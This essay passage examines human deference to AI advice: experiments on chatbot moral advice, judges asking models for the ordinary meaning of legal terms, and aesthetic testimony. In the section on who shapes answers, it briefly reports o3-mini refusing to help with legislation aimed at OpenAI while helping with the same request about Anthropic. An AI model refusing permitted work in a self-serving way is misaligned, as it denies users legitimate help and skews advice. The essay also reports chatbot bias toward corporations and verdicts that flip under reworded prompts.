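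The second study tested whether people care about an adviser's record. Landes and colleagues asked 490 people about the laptop or about a used car, and then had them try a chatbot called AdviceAI. Participants typed in two questions of their own and saw its advice on another dilemma. For half the participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33.4 and the good version's at 38.0.

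Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, with the sensible advice from the first study, and answered a second time. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, and the adviser who had just given bad advice (recommending potted plants) was as persuasive as the one who had given good advice. Selfish advice moved answers more (22.2 points) than altruistic advice (14.8).

Those averages include movement away from the advice as well as towards it. In the researchers' statistical model, the net shift towards the advice was smaller, at about 18 points after selfish advice from either version of the chatbot. After altruistic advice, it was about 6 points with the good version and 11 with the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

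This result doesn't fit the track-record argument as a description of what people do. If participants had deferred because they thought AdviceAI was usually right, its absurd answers should have made it less persuasive. Either they were responding to the reasons in the advice, in which case AdviceAI's record hardly mattered, or they were deferring without regard to that record, the only thing that could justify deferring. They may also have forgiven the chatbot quickly, since the useless version's rating rose from −33.4 to 0.6 after the sensible advice.

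In the third study, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given with the advice. They gave 663 people the good version of AdviceAI, which this time always recommended the selfish option. One group received the same reasons as before, such as that the extra $100 would be useful and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group received only the recommendation, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma added to keep the length equal. A third group received ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel unappreciated if sold for only $200.

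Together, the groups given good reasons and no reasons moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 (most selfish) to 50 (most altruistic). The recommendation alone moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the group given good reasons. Good reasons may have helped a little, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant and could be chance. Ridiculous reasons backfired, moving people 6.9 points towards keeping the promise.

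None of these shifts was large. If the advice to sell online counts as −50 on the scale, the first two groups moved 8.4 of a possible 75.3 points toward it, a weight of advice of about 0.11. Few participants can have deferred completely.

### Deferring or thinking again

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly. On their account, people briefly check the advice for obvious flaws and, if it seems good enough, are persuaded by the fact that the AI recommended it. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, which suggests that the reasons weren't what persuaded people.

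But good reasons add little if the reader can easily supply them herself, and the appeal of an extra $100 needs no explanation. A participant who reads only "sell the laptop for more money" may wonder why anyone would recommend that, look at the dilemma again and think of the money and the forgiving uncle. The version without reasons made this easier, because it restated the dilemma and mentioned the better offer. She would then be using the advice to guide her own thinking, as Hills recommends, and not deferring to it.

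Participants' reports help little in deciding between these explanations. Most participants denied that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answer. Those who had read good reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who had read none, but their answers did not change detectably more. Landes and colleagues take this as a sign that what people think of the advice has little to do with how much it changes their answers. Krügel's participants misjudged how much advice had influenced them, so it would be unwise to rely on such reports either way.

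The backfiring is also hard to interpret. Talk of sentient laptops is a good reason to ignore an adviser, but ignoring the advice would leave a person's view unchanged rather than push it the opposite way. Perhaps some participants reasoned that if this was the best argument for breaking the promise, the case for breaking it must be weak, which would be a kind of reflection. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise caution about it.

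The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice. Some people change their answers simply because they are asked again, and the experiment cannot show how many did. Being asked again is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the bridge experiment 77% favoured pushing after a bare recommendation from ChatGPT to push, compared with 23% after a bare recommendation not to. Bare recommendations therefore do influence people, though it is less clear how.

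A better test would add a group who reread the dilemma and reconsider it without a recommendation. Researchers could also tell some participants afterwards that the chatbot had chosen its recommendation by tossing a coin. Those who had deferred should then return to their first answer, because they would have no other reason to keep the new one, while those who had found their own reasons could keep it. Everyone could also get a new case, such as an uncle who has already thrown away his old computer, to see who can apply the reasons.

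My guess is that both happen, but this kind of reflection is less reassuring than it sounds. If one sentence in favour of pushing the stranger leads most people to find reasons to do it, and one sentence against leads most people to find reasons not to, the reasons are their own but the AI's advice has determined the conclusion. A daughter whose chatbot recommended the care home might be able to defend that choice well, but she might have defended the opposite choice equally well if the chatbot had recommended it.

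### Two weeks after the conversation

In these experiments, people read a few sentences of advice and answered immediately. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people hold long conversations with chatbots built from GPT-4o, then checked whether the effects lasted. One chatbot followed utilitarian principles, and the other followed duty-based ethics (deontology), which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

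Lyu and colleagues measured people's leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm would produce a better result overall, so a utilitarian would accept it and a strict believer in duties would reject it. In the other ten the harm would not be worth it, so both would reject it. The method, called process dissociation, turns the answers into two scores:

- utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when not worthwhile − share rejected when worthwhile
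- duty-based score = share of harms rejected when worthwhile ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

If someone rejects nine of the ten harms that are not worthwhile and four of the ten that are worthwhile, her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, because the benefits changed her answer half the time. Her duty-based score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, an estimate of how often she rejects harm when the benefits do not determine her answer. Two scores can show that a person has become more utilitarian without becoming less attached to duties.

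In the first experiment, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone once more. On a standardised scale, average scores changed as follows:

| Chatbot and score | Before | Just after talking | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based chatbot: duty-based score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
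| Utilitarian chatbot: utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

About 72% of the duty-based shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained after two weeks. Neither chatbot significantly changed people's scores on the theory it did not support.

Lyu and colleagues think the lasting effect shows that people had absorbed the arguments and were not just being agreeable. That is plausible, since nobody was there to agree with at the end. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated decisions they remembered. People can also hold a belief for weeks without understanding the reasons for it, just as they can remember a doctor's advice long after forgetting the explanation.

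The second experiment tested whether the effect extended beyond the dilemmas. After answering the dilemmas alone or with one of the chatbots, 274 Americans imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, firearm restrictions, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots' instructions did not concern any of these policies.

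The duty-based chatbot raised people's duty-based scores, which in turn lowered their support for new policies. The estimated effect was negative for agreement with ten of the 11 policies and for voting intentions on all 11. The largest effect, for abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The policies appeal to different political camps, so the chatbot did not push people to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it made people warier of actively approving anything that might be wrong, and so more inclined to leave things as they were. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care mainly about consequences can still disagree about what the consequences would be.

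These figures estimate only the part of each change in policy support that resulted from changes in the duty-based scores. That part can be negative even if overall support for a policy was no lower than among people who had not used a chatbot. Soon after the conversations, participants reported how they would vote on imaginary proposals, so the experiment does not show whether the effect on policies would last or change real votes.

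### Religious people and the authority of chatbots

Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to ask a chatbot for moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys, of 348 and 347 Americans, in which people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. This may be surprising, since religious people have scripture and clergy to turn to, and the Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in the place of God.

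The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. The researchers measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources unrelated to AI or religion. In their statistical model, this habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters accounted for a further 21% and 23%.

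The evidence about authority is weaker. In the second survey, religious people were no longer significantly more likely to see chatbots as moral authorities after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and the other control variables. Two other explanations did worse. The belief that moral questions have objective answers explained almost none of the link, though people who hold it might be expected to care less whether an answer comes from a priest or a machine. General respect for authority seemed to matter when considered alone, but added nothing once the model included the other explanations.

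*God or the machine* (2026) linked stronger religious belief to more negative attitudes towards AI, in surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can be anxious about AI in general and still ask it things. There is also some experimental evidence that religious thoughts can increase reliance on AI, though this evidence doesn't cover moral questions. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which researchers prompted half the participants to think about God, for example with religious music in a dentist's waiting room, and then studied how much participants relied on AI recommendations about things like dental treatments and financial products.

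Zheng and colleagues measured how often people ask chatbots for advice, and do not claim that those people follow it. People who ask often might even defer to the chatbot less. A woman who asks her priest, her aunt and a chatbot about her father will often get three different answers, so she cannot defer to all of them.

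## Asking AI what a legal text means

The daughter couldn't use a survey to find out what her father meant by "don't let me be a burden," because the answer depends on him. Courts often face questions of meaning that look easier to check. If an insurance policy covers "landscaping," a judge may want to know what ordinary English speakers take that word to mean. Researchers could ask them and compare their answers with an AI's, which makes law a good test of deference to AI on meaning.

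The ordinary meaning of a legal text is what it would convey to a competent everyday speaker of the language. It matters most to textualists, who think judges should apply a law's words as an ordinary reader would understand them, whatever its drafters hoped to achieve. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, explain that all the justices of the US Supreme Court now take some version of this approach to statutes, and that most textualists regard ordinary meaning as partly an empirical question. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions.

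If ordinary meaning is whatever such a poll would find, the track-record argument seems to apply. A language model was trained on the writing of millions of people, so it might predict the poll better than a judge, who is one speaker with a lawyer's education.

### A trampoline and a gun

James Snell, a landscaper, was sued after a child was hurt on a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's back garden. His insurance covered accidents arising from his landscaping work, but the insurer refused to defend him. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the insurer. Kevin Newsom, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion describing how he had tried to decide whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. Dictionaries had given him no clear test for what counts, such as whether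 an improvement has to be natural, so he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping".

Newsom's main reason was that models learn from everyday language, "from Hemingway novels and Ph.D. dissertations to gossip rags and comment threads." He added that they take account of context, that anyone can use them, and that they are more transparent than the process publishers use to compile dictionaries. He also thought them "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries and canons" (canons are traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts). But he wanted a model to be only "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit." He stressed that no judge should ask a chatbot what a word means and then "mechanistically apply it to her facts and render judgment."

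His second experiment came a few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) was considering the sentence of a man who had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal guidelines recommend a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes him calling this "a humble little mini-experiment." The wording of the answers varied, but he found a "common core" in them, which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. On that reading, Deleon had not physically restrained the cashier.

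Chatbot answers did not decide either case. Snell lost because his insurance application had ruled out installing playground equipment, according to Law360's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2022). In Deleon's case, earlier decisions bound the court. The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that Newsom thought those decisions were wrong but voted for the harsher sentence.

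Newsom was not troubled that the chatbots' wording varied, because millions of people would also give slightly different answers if surveyed. This is the weakest part of his case, because thirty answers from three chatbots are not equivalent to the opinions of thirty people. A chatbot's wording varies because the software chooses each word partly at random, so ten answers from one model show how consistent that model is, not how much Americans agree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with a survey of 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how long a traffic stop should take. The models' answers often fell within the human range but were more alike than the people's.

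Newsom also noted that the chatbots agreed with the dictionary definitions of "physically" and "restrained." This agreement may be weaker support than it seems. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) think, in *Prompting from the bench*, that a model asked about a word probably draws on what people have written about the word, including dictionary definitions, and not on how they use it. If so, the chatbots' answers are not independent of the dictionaries.

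### Generative interpretation

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the fullest case for this use of AI in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which gave the practice its name. They worked through a series of contract disputes and argued that models can find the ordinary meaning of a term in context, measure how ambiguous it is, and fill gaps the parties left. In their view, a model only has to be good enough to replace more expensive methods and harder to misuse than those methods.

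One way to measure a term's ambiguity is to look at the probabilities a model assigns to different answers. If it gives "yes" a probability of 95%, the term looks clear, and at 55% it looks ambiguous. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that nobody has shown why these numbers should measure meaning. A probability of 55% is the chance that the model will write "yes" next, which could be quite different from the share of speakers who would agree.

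Surveys can help close this gap. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), McAdams and Engel asked GPT how many people would count a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects as a "vehicle," and compared its answers with law professor Kevin Tobia's earlier survey of about 2,800 people. After trying several prompts, they found one whose results matched the survey reasonably well. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play 2,835 people with realistic demographic profiles, one for each of Tobia's participants. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.915).

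These results are encouraging, but Tobia published his survey in 2020, so the models may have learned from it or from articles about it. McAdams and Engel also chose their prompt because it matched survey answers they already had. A judge interpreting a new word has no survey to guide that choice, and if she had one she would not need the model. Howell's dilemma about moral track records applies here too, but it is milder because researchers can test a model on hundreds of surveyed words, and a model that does well on those will probably do well on similar words that nobody has surveyed.

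A court could also simply run the survey itself. Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for just under seven minutes' work. Participants' pay totaled about $700 for answers to 25 questions, which is very little compared with the usual costs of a lawsuit.

A model would be more useful for old laws, because textualists want to know what a statute conveyed when it passed, and nobody can now survey the readers of 1791. McAdams and Engel explored whether GPT could pick up what words meant in the 1950s. But a model's accuracy is also hardest to check for old laws, because nobody can compare its answers with those of the original readers.

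### Nine ways to ask the same question

Critics of generative interpretation have complained most that its answers are unstable. Grimmelmann and colleagues reran some of its supporters' examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often by enough to affect who would win the case.

Purushothama and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. An earlier study had collected opinions on these scenarios from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each scenario. In one, Steve's policy covers accessories "while in or on the car," and a minor accident damages his GPS. The question is whether ordinary speakers would consider the GPS an "accessory" that the policy covers.

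The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine formats. In the simplest, they asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no." In others, they reversed this to "no or yes," offered options A and B, or asked whether the model agreed that the person was, or was not, covered. The facts stayed the same, so a model's verdict on a scenario should have been the same in every format. This happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. When the researchers asked Llama 70B, a large model, whether it agreed that the person was not covered, rather than that he was, the share of its verdicts in the policyholder's favour shifted by 46 percentage points. Three small or medium-sized models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios in the simplest format, which suggests that they were ignoring the facts.

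The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the best model look less consistent than it was, because a single odd verdict out of nine counts as a failure. People also struggle with questions like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats on 125 of the 138 scenarios. That is still not consistent enough for a court, because a lawyer who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until she got it. Waldon and colleagues showed that very slight changes to the prompts for Newsom's two queries produced opposite answers. Newsom's guess that models are hard to manipulate therefore looks wrong, at least for the models of that time.

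GPT-4 also came closest to human opinion. In the simplest format, its probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people thought the policy paid (R² = 0.60). The better version of Llama 70B reached 52%, and no other model exceeded 27% in any format. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, although the researchers needed the human answers to set the cut-off. Always guessing that the policy paid would have been right 61% of the time.

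In one of the cases GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor named Belinda fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people did.

Purushothama and colleagues think that a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose. That depends on how often judges are wrong without it, and such a tool could still improve on a judge with a dictionary. In a study of terms from real American cases, Eric Martínez found that GPT-4's answers matched those of most laypeople on 78% of the items, and concluded that models can track ordinary people's understanding at least as well as courts do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research in which the traditional tools (dictionaries, searches of large text collections and people's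 intuitions) gave conflicting answers, and in which readers' policy preferences affected even whether they thought a text was ambiguous.

These models are also old. GPT-2, the oldest, dates from 2019, GPT-4 from 2023, and the newest version of Llama tested from late 2024. The researchers chose models that, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They wanted to test Newsom's assumption that a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a good judge of ordinary meaning, and their results are strong evidence that it is not. The results are much weaker evidence about current chatbots, which go through much more training after that first stage.

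Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, in this way. Its verdicts were fairly steady across different wordings when it reasoned before answering, but they still did not match people's well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes leading models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though still capable of implausible answers. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may be steadier and match people better. Developers can probably fix the instability. But a model can pass a consistency test and still be wrong, as with moral advice, so a court would still need to compare its answers with people's.

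### Who shapes the answers

A different complaint is that companies decide how their models behave. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) points out that Newsom's argument describes only the first stage of training. After that stage alone, a model might respond to "What is landscaping?" with "What is hiking? What is baseball?", because lists of questions are common online. Companies then train it further to be helpful and polite, often on examples written by a small number of researchers and contractors or by other models. This changes its language. ChatGPT, for example, uses the word "delve" far more than most Americans do, which Curl and colleagues attribute to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. The language of the model a judge consults therefore differs somewhat from that of the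 gossip rags and comment threads it first trained on.

Some changes are deliberate. Users discovered that xAI had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and reversed the change. When Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it helped when they asked the same about Anthropic. They worry that a company could also change how its model defines a word in order to win a lawsuit, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Neither example is a case of this, and they do not report one.

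A model's answers can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Patel and colleagues found that models tended to give answers more favourable to the government and to corporations than people did. The models' answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers call for more work to confirm this, and they studied judgments about what is reasonable rather than what a word means. But a bias towards corporations would matter a great deal in a dispute like Snell's, between an insurer and its customer.

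Judges already rely on clerks and dictionaries, but Curl and colleagues give two reasons to treat AI differently. First, a judge chooses and employs her own clerks, whereas a company controls its model and can change it at any time. Second, they think judges will defer more to a chatbot than to a dictionary, because a dictionary only defines a word, while a chatbot will also say how it applies to the case. This is a good reason for caution, although it does not show that chatbots are more biased than dictionaries.

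Courts could reduce the risk. Waldon and colleagues recommend using open models, trying several models and prompts, and recording the settings. Kruse proposes a fixed prompt that nobody can adjust to suit a case. If a court used a fixed copy of an open model, its maker could not alter it during a trial, and researchers could look for bias before any case arose. These measures would not by themselves remove a bias the model already had, but they would make it easier to find.

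### What a perfect model would leave open

If a model perfectly predicted every survey of ordinary speakers, its answers would no longer depend on irrelevant wording, and they would favour corporations only if the public did. The only remaining worry about companies would be the practical one of making sure nobody changed the model later. Pruss and Allen (2025) still object in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, even assuming that models can become highly accurate.

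A well-known example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park." A pushchair fits one dictionary definition of "vehicle," a means of carrying something, but few people in a park would call it one. A perfect model could predict whether people would count a pushchair as a vehicle if they saw only the word, if they saw the whole sign, or if they also knew that the rule was meant to prevent accidents. These predictions might differ, and somebody has to choose which one matters.

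Supreme Court justices disagreed in this way in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) about whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex protected gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, for the majority, held that it did, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is punishing him for something it would accept in a woman. Justice Alito objected that hardly anyone surveyed in 1964 would have read the law that way. He was probably right about that, but Gorsuch thought the words could apply to cases their drafters had not imagined, so a perfect model of public opinion in 1964 would not have ended the disagreement.

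In Snell's case, suppose a perfect model predicts that 55% of people would call installing the trampoline landscaping. A judge who follows the majority would rule for Snell, but a judge who thinks nearly everyone must share an ordinary meaning would not. Courts often read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, and a judge who did so might rule for him even if the figure were 40%. Suppose also that the figure falls to 20% when people read the application that ruled out playground equipment. Even if the model is right about all these figures, the court still has to decide which one to use.

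| What a perfect model could predict | What the court would have to decide |
|---|---|
| How many people would call the work landscaping | How many are enough |
| How their answers change when they read the application | Whether the application counts |
| How people used the word when Snell bought the policy | Whether public usage matters more than what he and the insurer both meant |

The questions on the left are factual, and a judge could reasonably defer on them to a model with a good enough record. The questions on the right are about what should count as the meaning. Some have answers in existing law, which a model might know better than the judge does. If the law leaves a question open, a survey cannot answer it.

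Fact and choice are harder to separate when the word itself expresses a judgment. Tobia found that people's idea of a "reasonable" amount tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If a court adopts the public's view of how long police may reasonably detain a driver, it adopts some of the public's moral opinions as well as the public's use of the word.

Pruss and Allen also argue that a judge has a duty to decide the case herself. She would fail in that duty if she handed the decision to a poll, or to a model that predicted the poll, just as she would if she tossed a coin. The comparison is a little unfair, since a poll, unlike a coin toss, is evidence about how people use words. Judges also routinely defer to other people's decisions, as Newsom did when he voted for a sentence he thought rested on a mistake.

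But precedent has practical authority, like the fire chief's over her crew. The legal system gives earlier decisions the power to bind later judges, even when they are wrong. A model that can accurately describe how people use "restrained" has at most epistemic authority. Its accuracy doesn't give it a judge's right to decide that common usage should determine how long a man spends in prison. A judge also has to give her reasons in public, and a higher court can overrule her.

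Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that people usually accept judges' opinions because the opinions are supposed to record the work of getting from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without doing that work. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's decision. A perfect record on surveys would not show that such a decision was right, because no survey covers the whole case. This is a strong objection to letting a model decide cases, but not to consulting one about how words are used. A judge who relies on a survey can still do the legal reasoning herself, provided she explains why the survey matters.

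Pruss and Allen make a similar distinction. They expect judges to use models as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, but insist that no judge should ask a model whether a parent with a pushchair broke the rule. Newsom likewise asked only what "physically restrained" means, and left it to the court to apply the answer. In practice, answering the general question can settle the particular one. Once a judge has decided that ordinary meaning governs Deleon's sentence, and has accepted that restraint requires tangible force, she has very little left to decide about a man who only pointed a gun. If she wants the decision to be her own, she has to word the question in general terms and also be able to defend her choice to go by ordinary meaning.

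However, *Generative Gap Filling* cites a standard American statement of contract law under which courts should follow the meaning the parties themselves attached to their words. If Snell and his insurer had both always taken "landscaping" to include trampolines, even a perfect model of how ordinary speakers use the word would not settle what the contract meant.

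## Interpreting art, scripture and other people

A survey of ordinary speakers could not establish whether a novel is good, but a model trained on enough reviews might predict what the best critics would think of it. Many philosophers of art think a reader should not adopt that verdict without reading the novel, even if the verdict is correct, whereas the track-record argument implies that she should.

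Most of them start from the acquaintance principle, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim set out in 1980. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. Kant had made a similar point in 1790, writing that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it will neither make him agree nor prove him wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Kant seems to have been the first to rule out testimony as a ground for aesthetic judgments in particular.

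Taken literally, the principle is too strict. A photograph is enough to show that Audrey Hepburn was beautiful, so the principle's defenders usually accept a good reproduction in place of the original. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, adds that people can reasonably believe there are great poems in Chinese without having read any. The narrower principle that remains is that nobody should conclude that a particular painting is beautiful, or a particular novel good, only because someone said so.

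### Taking a critic's word

One explanation is that a critic's word cannot give anyone knowledge, perhaps because critics disagree so much that nobody can tell which are reliable. Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, replies that so much disagreement would also undermine a reader's own opinions, even of novels she has read. Howell made a similar argument about morality.

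Hopkins prefers a different kind of pessimism, on which testimony can provide aesthetic knowledge but people should not rely on it. If a man has seen forty films on a friend's recommendation and agreed with her about each one, her word is good evidence about the forty-first. If it would still be wrong for him to believe that film is excellent before seeing it, the reason cannot be that she is unreliable.

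Hopkins points out that experts already follow a rule against using available knowledge, though such a rule sounds strange. A philosopher may think a colleague is a better philosopher than she is and still not adopt his conclusion until she has worked through the argument, because working through arguments is her job. Hopkins suggests two possible rules of this kind for art, without endorsing either. One is Wollheim's principle, and the other requires a person to grasp what makes the work good, such as the shape, colour and texture of a beautiful pot.

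Hills, who thinks people should aim at moral understanding, takes a similar view of art. In her example, the editor of a film magazine tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made, and it would be odd for Evelyn to form a confident opinion on that basis. The philosopher Thi Nguyen thinks the point of engaging with art is to form judgments, which matters more than getting them right. He compares deferring to others about art to running a marathon by taking a taxi to the finish line.

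The taxi comparison suits someone who reads for pleasure, but sometimes people need a correct judgment. Fileva's main example comes from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Cordelia is a hard-working violinist with no real talent, and her equally untalented teacher, Miss Beevor, believes she is a genius. A famous violin teacher hears Cordelia play and is appalled. Fileva thinks Miss Beevor is entitled to simply take his word for it, since he is far better qualified to judge and Cordelia is about to stake her future on her playing.

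Miss Beevor's case is hard for Hopkins. He allows people to rely on a recommendation when they choose a film, because they can't see every film first and can't choose sensibly without an opinion. But once they have seen the film, Hopkins thinks a friend's view should count for nothing, even if they can't make up their minds about it. Miss Beevor has heard Cordelia play many times, so by the same reasoning she should ignore the famous teacher, which would be bad for Cordelia. Fileva suspects that Hopkins's example seems convincing only because our friends are usually no better at judging films than we are.

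Her optimism is limited to advisers who are better placed to judge, and such advisers clearly exist for some aesthetic questions. A reader who thinks a plot is original should defer to someone who has read the twenty earlier novels that used it. An AI could be very useful here because it has learned from far more novels than the reader has.

Deferring about art may be legitimate, but Fileva argues that people dislike it so much because it seldom serves their interests. Most people want to find art they enjoy and to think well of their own taste. Someone who loves a novel may enjoy it less after learning from a better judge that it is worthless, and usually gains nothing. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot whether her favourite novel is any good breaks no rule, but she may well regret asking.

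### A rod in the ground

Some works of art hardly need to be seen to be appreciated. *Vertical Earth Kilometer*, by the American artist Walter De Maria, is a brass rod a kilometre long, sunk into the ground in a park in Kassel, Germany. Visitors see only its top end, a disc about five centimetres wide. Someone who has read this description may be able to appreciate the work about as well as someone who has stood over it.

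In conceptual art, the idea tends to matter more than the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Art* places it in the tradition of Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a urinal under the title *Fountain*. Several philosophers treat such works as counterexamples to the acquaintance principle, because a description seems to be enough to judge them.

*In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) replies that these judgments are artistic, not aesthetic. Calling *Fountain* a seminal work is a claim about its place in art history, and nobody doubts that people can learn this from a book. The principle covers only aesthetic qualities such as grace or balance, and some conceptual works may have none that matter.

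The reply preserves the principle by narrowing it. Much of what people might ask a chatbot about art, such as what a work responded to, whom it influenced and why critics admired it, falls into the category Sauchelli calls artistic. Even a strict pessimist can accept testimony on these questions.

### Seeing what a novel means

A woman who finishes a novel might ask a chatbot whether it is good and why the narrator lies about his brother. She could memorise the chatbot's verdict on the novel and repeat it to others, but its explanation of the lie is of little use unless it changes how she reads the scenes with the brother.

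Page (2025), in *Aesthetic Communication*, distinguishes making sense of a work, which includes seeing how its parts fit together, from knowing why it is good. He accepts that anyone who knows what "graceful" means can understand the claim that a symphony is graceful. But he argues that when people try to convey what is distinctive about a particular work, they usually fail unless the listener knows the work too. If he is right, a reader who had never opened a novel could get things to say about it from a chatbot's essay, but not much understanding of it.

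The case is less clear when she has read the book. Hazlett argues in *Testimony, Understanding, and Art Criticism* that one person can give another an understanding of why a work succeeds. His example is the critic Roger Ebert's explanation that *Jaws* is so suspenseful because Spielberg keeps the shark out of sight for most of the film. Ebert compared the unseen shark to Hitchcock's bomb under the table, which creates suspense as long as it does not explode. Hazlett thinks a listener can come to understand by accepting an explanation like this. Philosophers who think understanding cannot be passed on usually imagine a speaker who only states that something is so, without explaining why.

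The obvious objection is that a viewer who sees how the hidden shark creates suspense no longer needs Ebert. Hazlett replies that she still depends on him in three ways:

- She would drop the explanation if she discovered that he knew nothing about films.
- She could refer anyone who challenged it to him.
- She could blame him if it turned out to be wrong.

This seems right about some viewers but not all. One viewer might watch the film again, notice that she relaxes whenever the shark appears, and believe the explanation regardless of who gave it. Another might find it neat and accept it because Ebert was an expert. Both could repeat it equally well. The second viewer understands how the explanation would work but trusts Ebert that it is correct, much as the daughter might follow an argument for the care home but rely on the AI for one of its premises.

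Hazlett also describes how easily people can see what is not there. Someone tells a visitor that two dark lines in the distance are the key to the beauty of a Turner watercolour. The visitor looks, imagines the picture without them, and begins to see how they balance the boats in the foreground. Then the speaker admits it was a joke. A chatbot can produce a plausible reading of almost any passage, so the feeling that a reading fits is weak evidence that it is right. A reader could ask the chatbot to argue for the opposite reading and see whether that seems to fit too.

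Hazlett's conclusion is about why a work has a quality such as suspense. He leaves open whether people can pass on an understanding of the work itself, which is what the woman wanted when she asked about the narrator.

### Hume's ideal critic

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how some judgments of art could be better than others if beauty depends on feeling. He answered that some people are better judges because they have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised judging and comparing many works, and are free from prejudice. Where such critics agree, their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

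A language model seems to fit much of this description, and one could argue that it comes closer to Hume's ideal than any human critic has. Its training covers more novels, poems and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime. It can compare one sonnet with thousands of others and pick out small patterns of rhythm and wording. It also has no friendships or rivalries with poets to bias its judgment.

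The argument leaves out the role of feeling. Hume's critics judge a poem by the pleasure it gives them, and their other qualities make that pleasure a good guide. As far as anyone knows, a model feels nothing when it processes a poem. Its verdict comes from what other people wrote about their reactions, so its agreement with the critics about Homer adds little to what they had already said.

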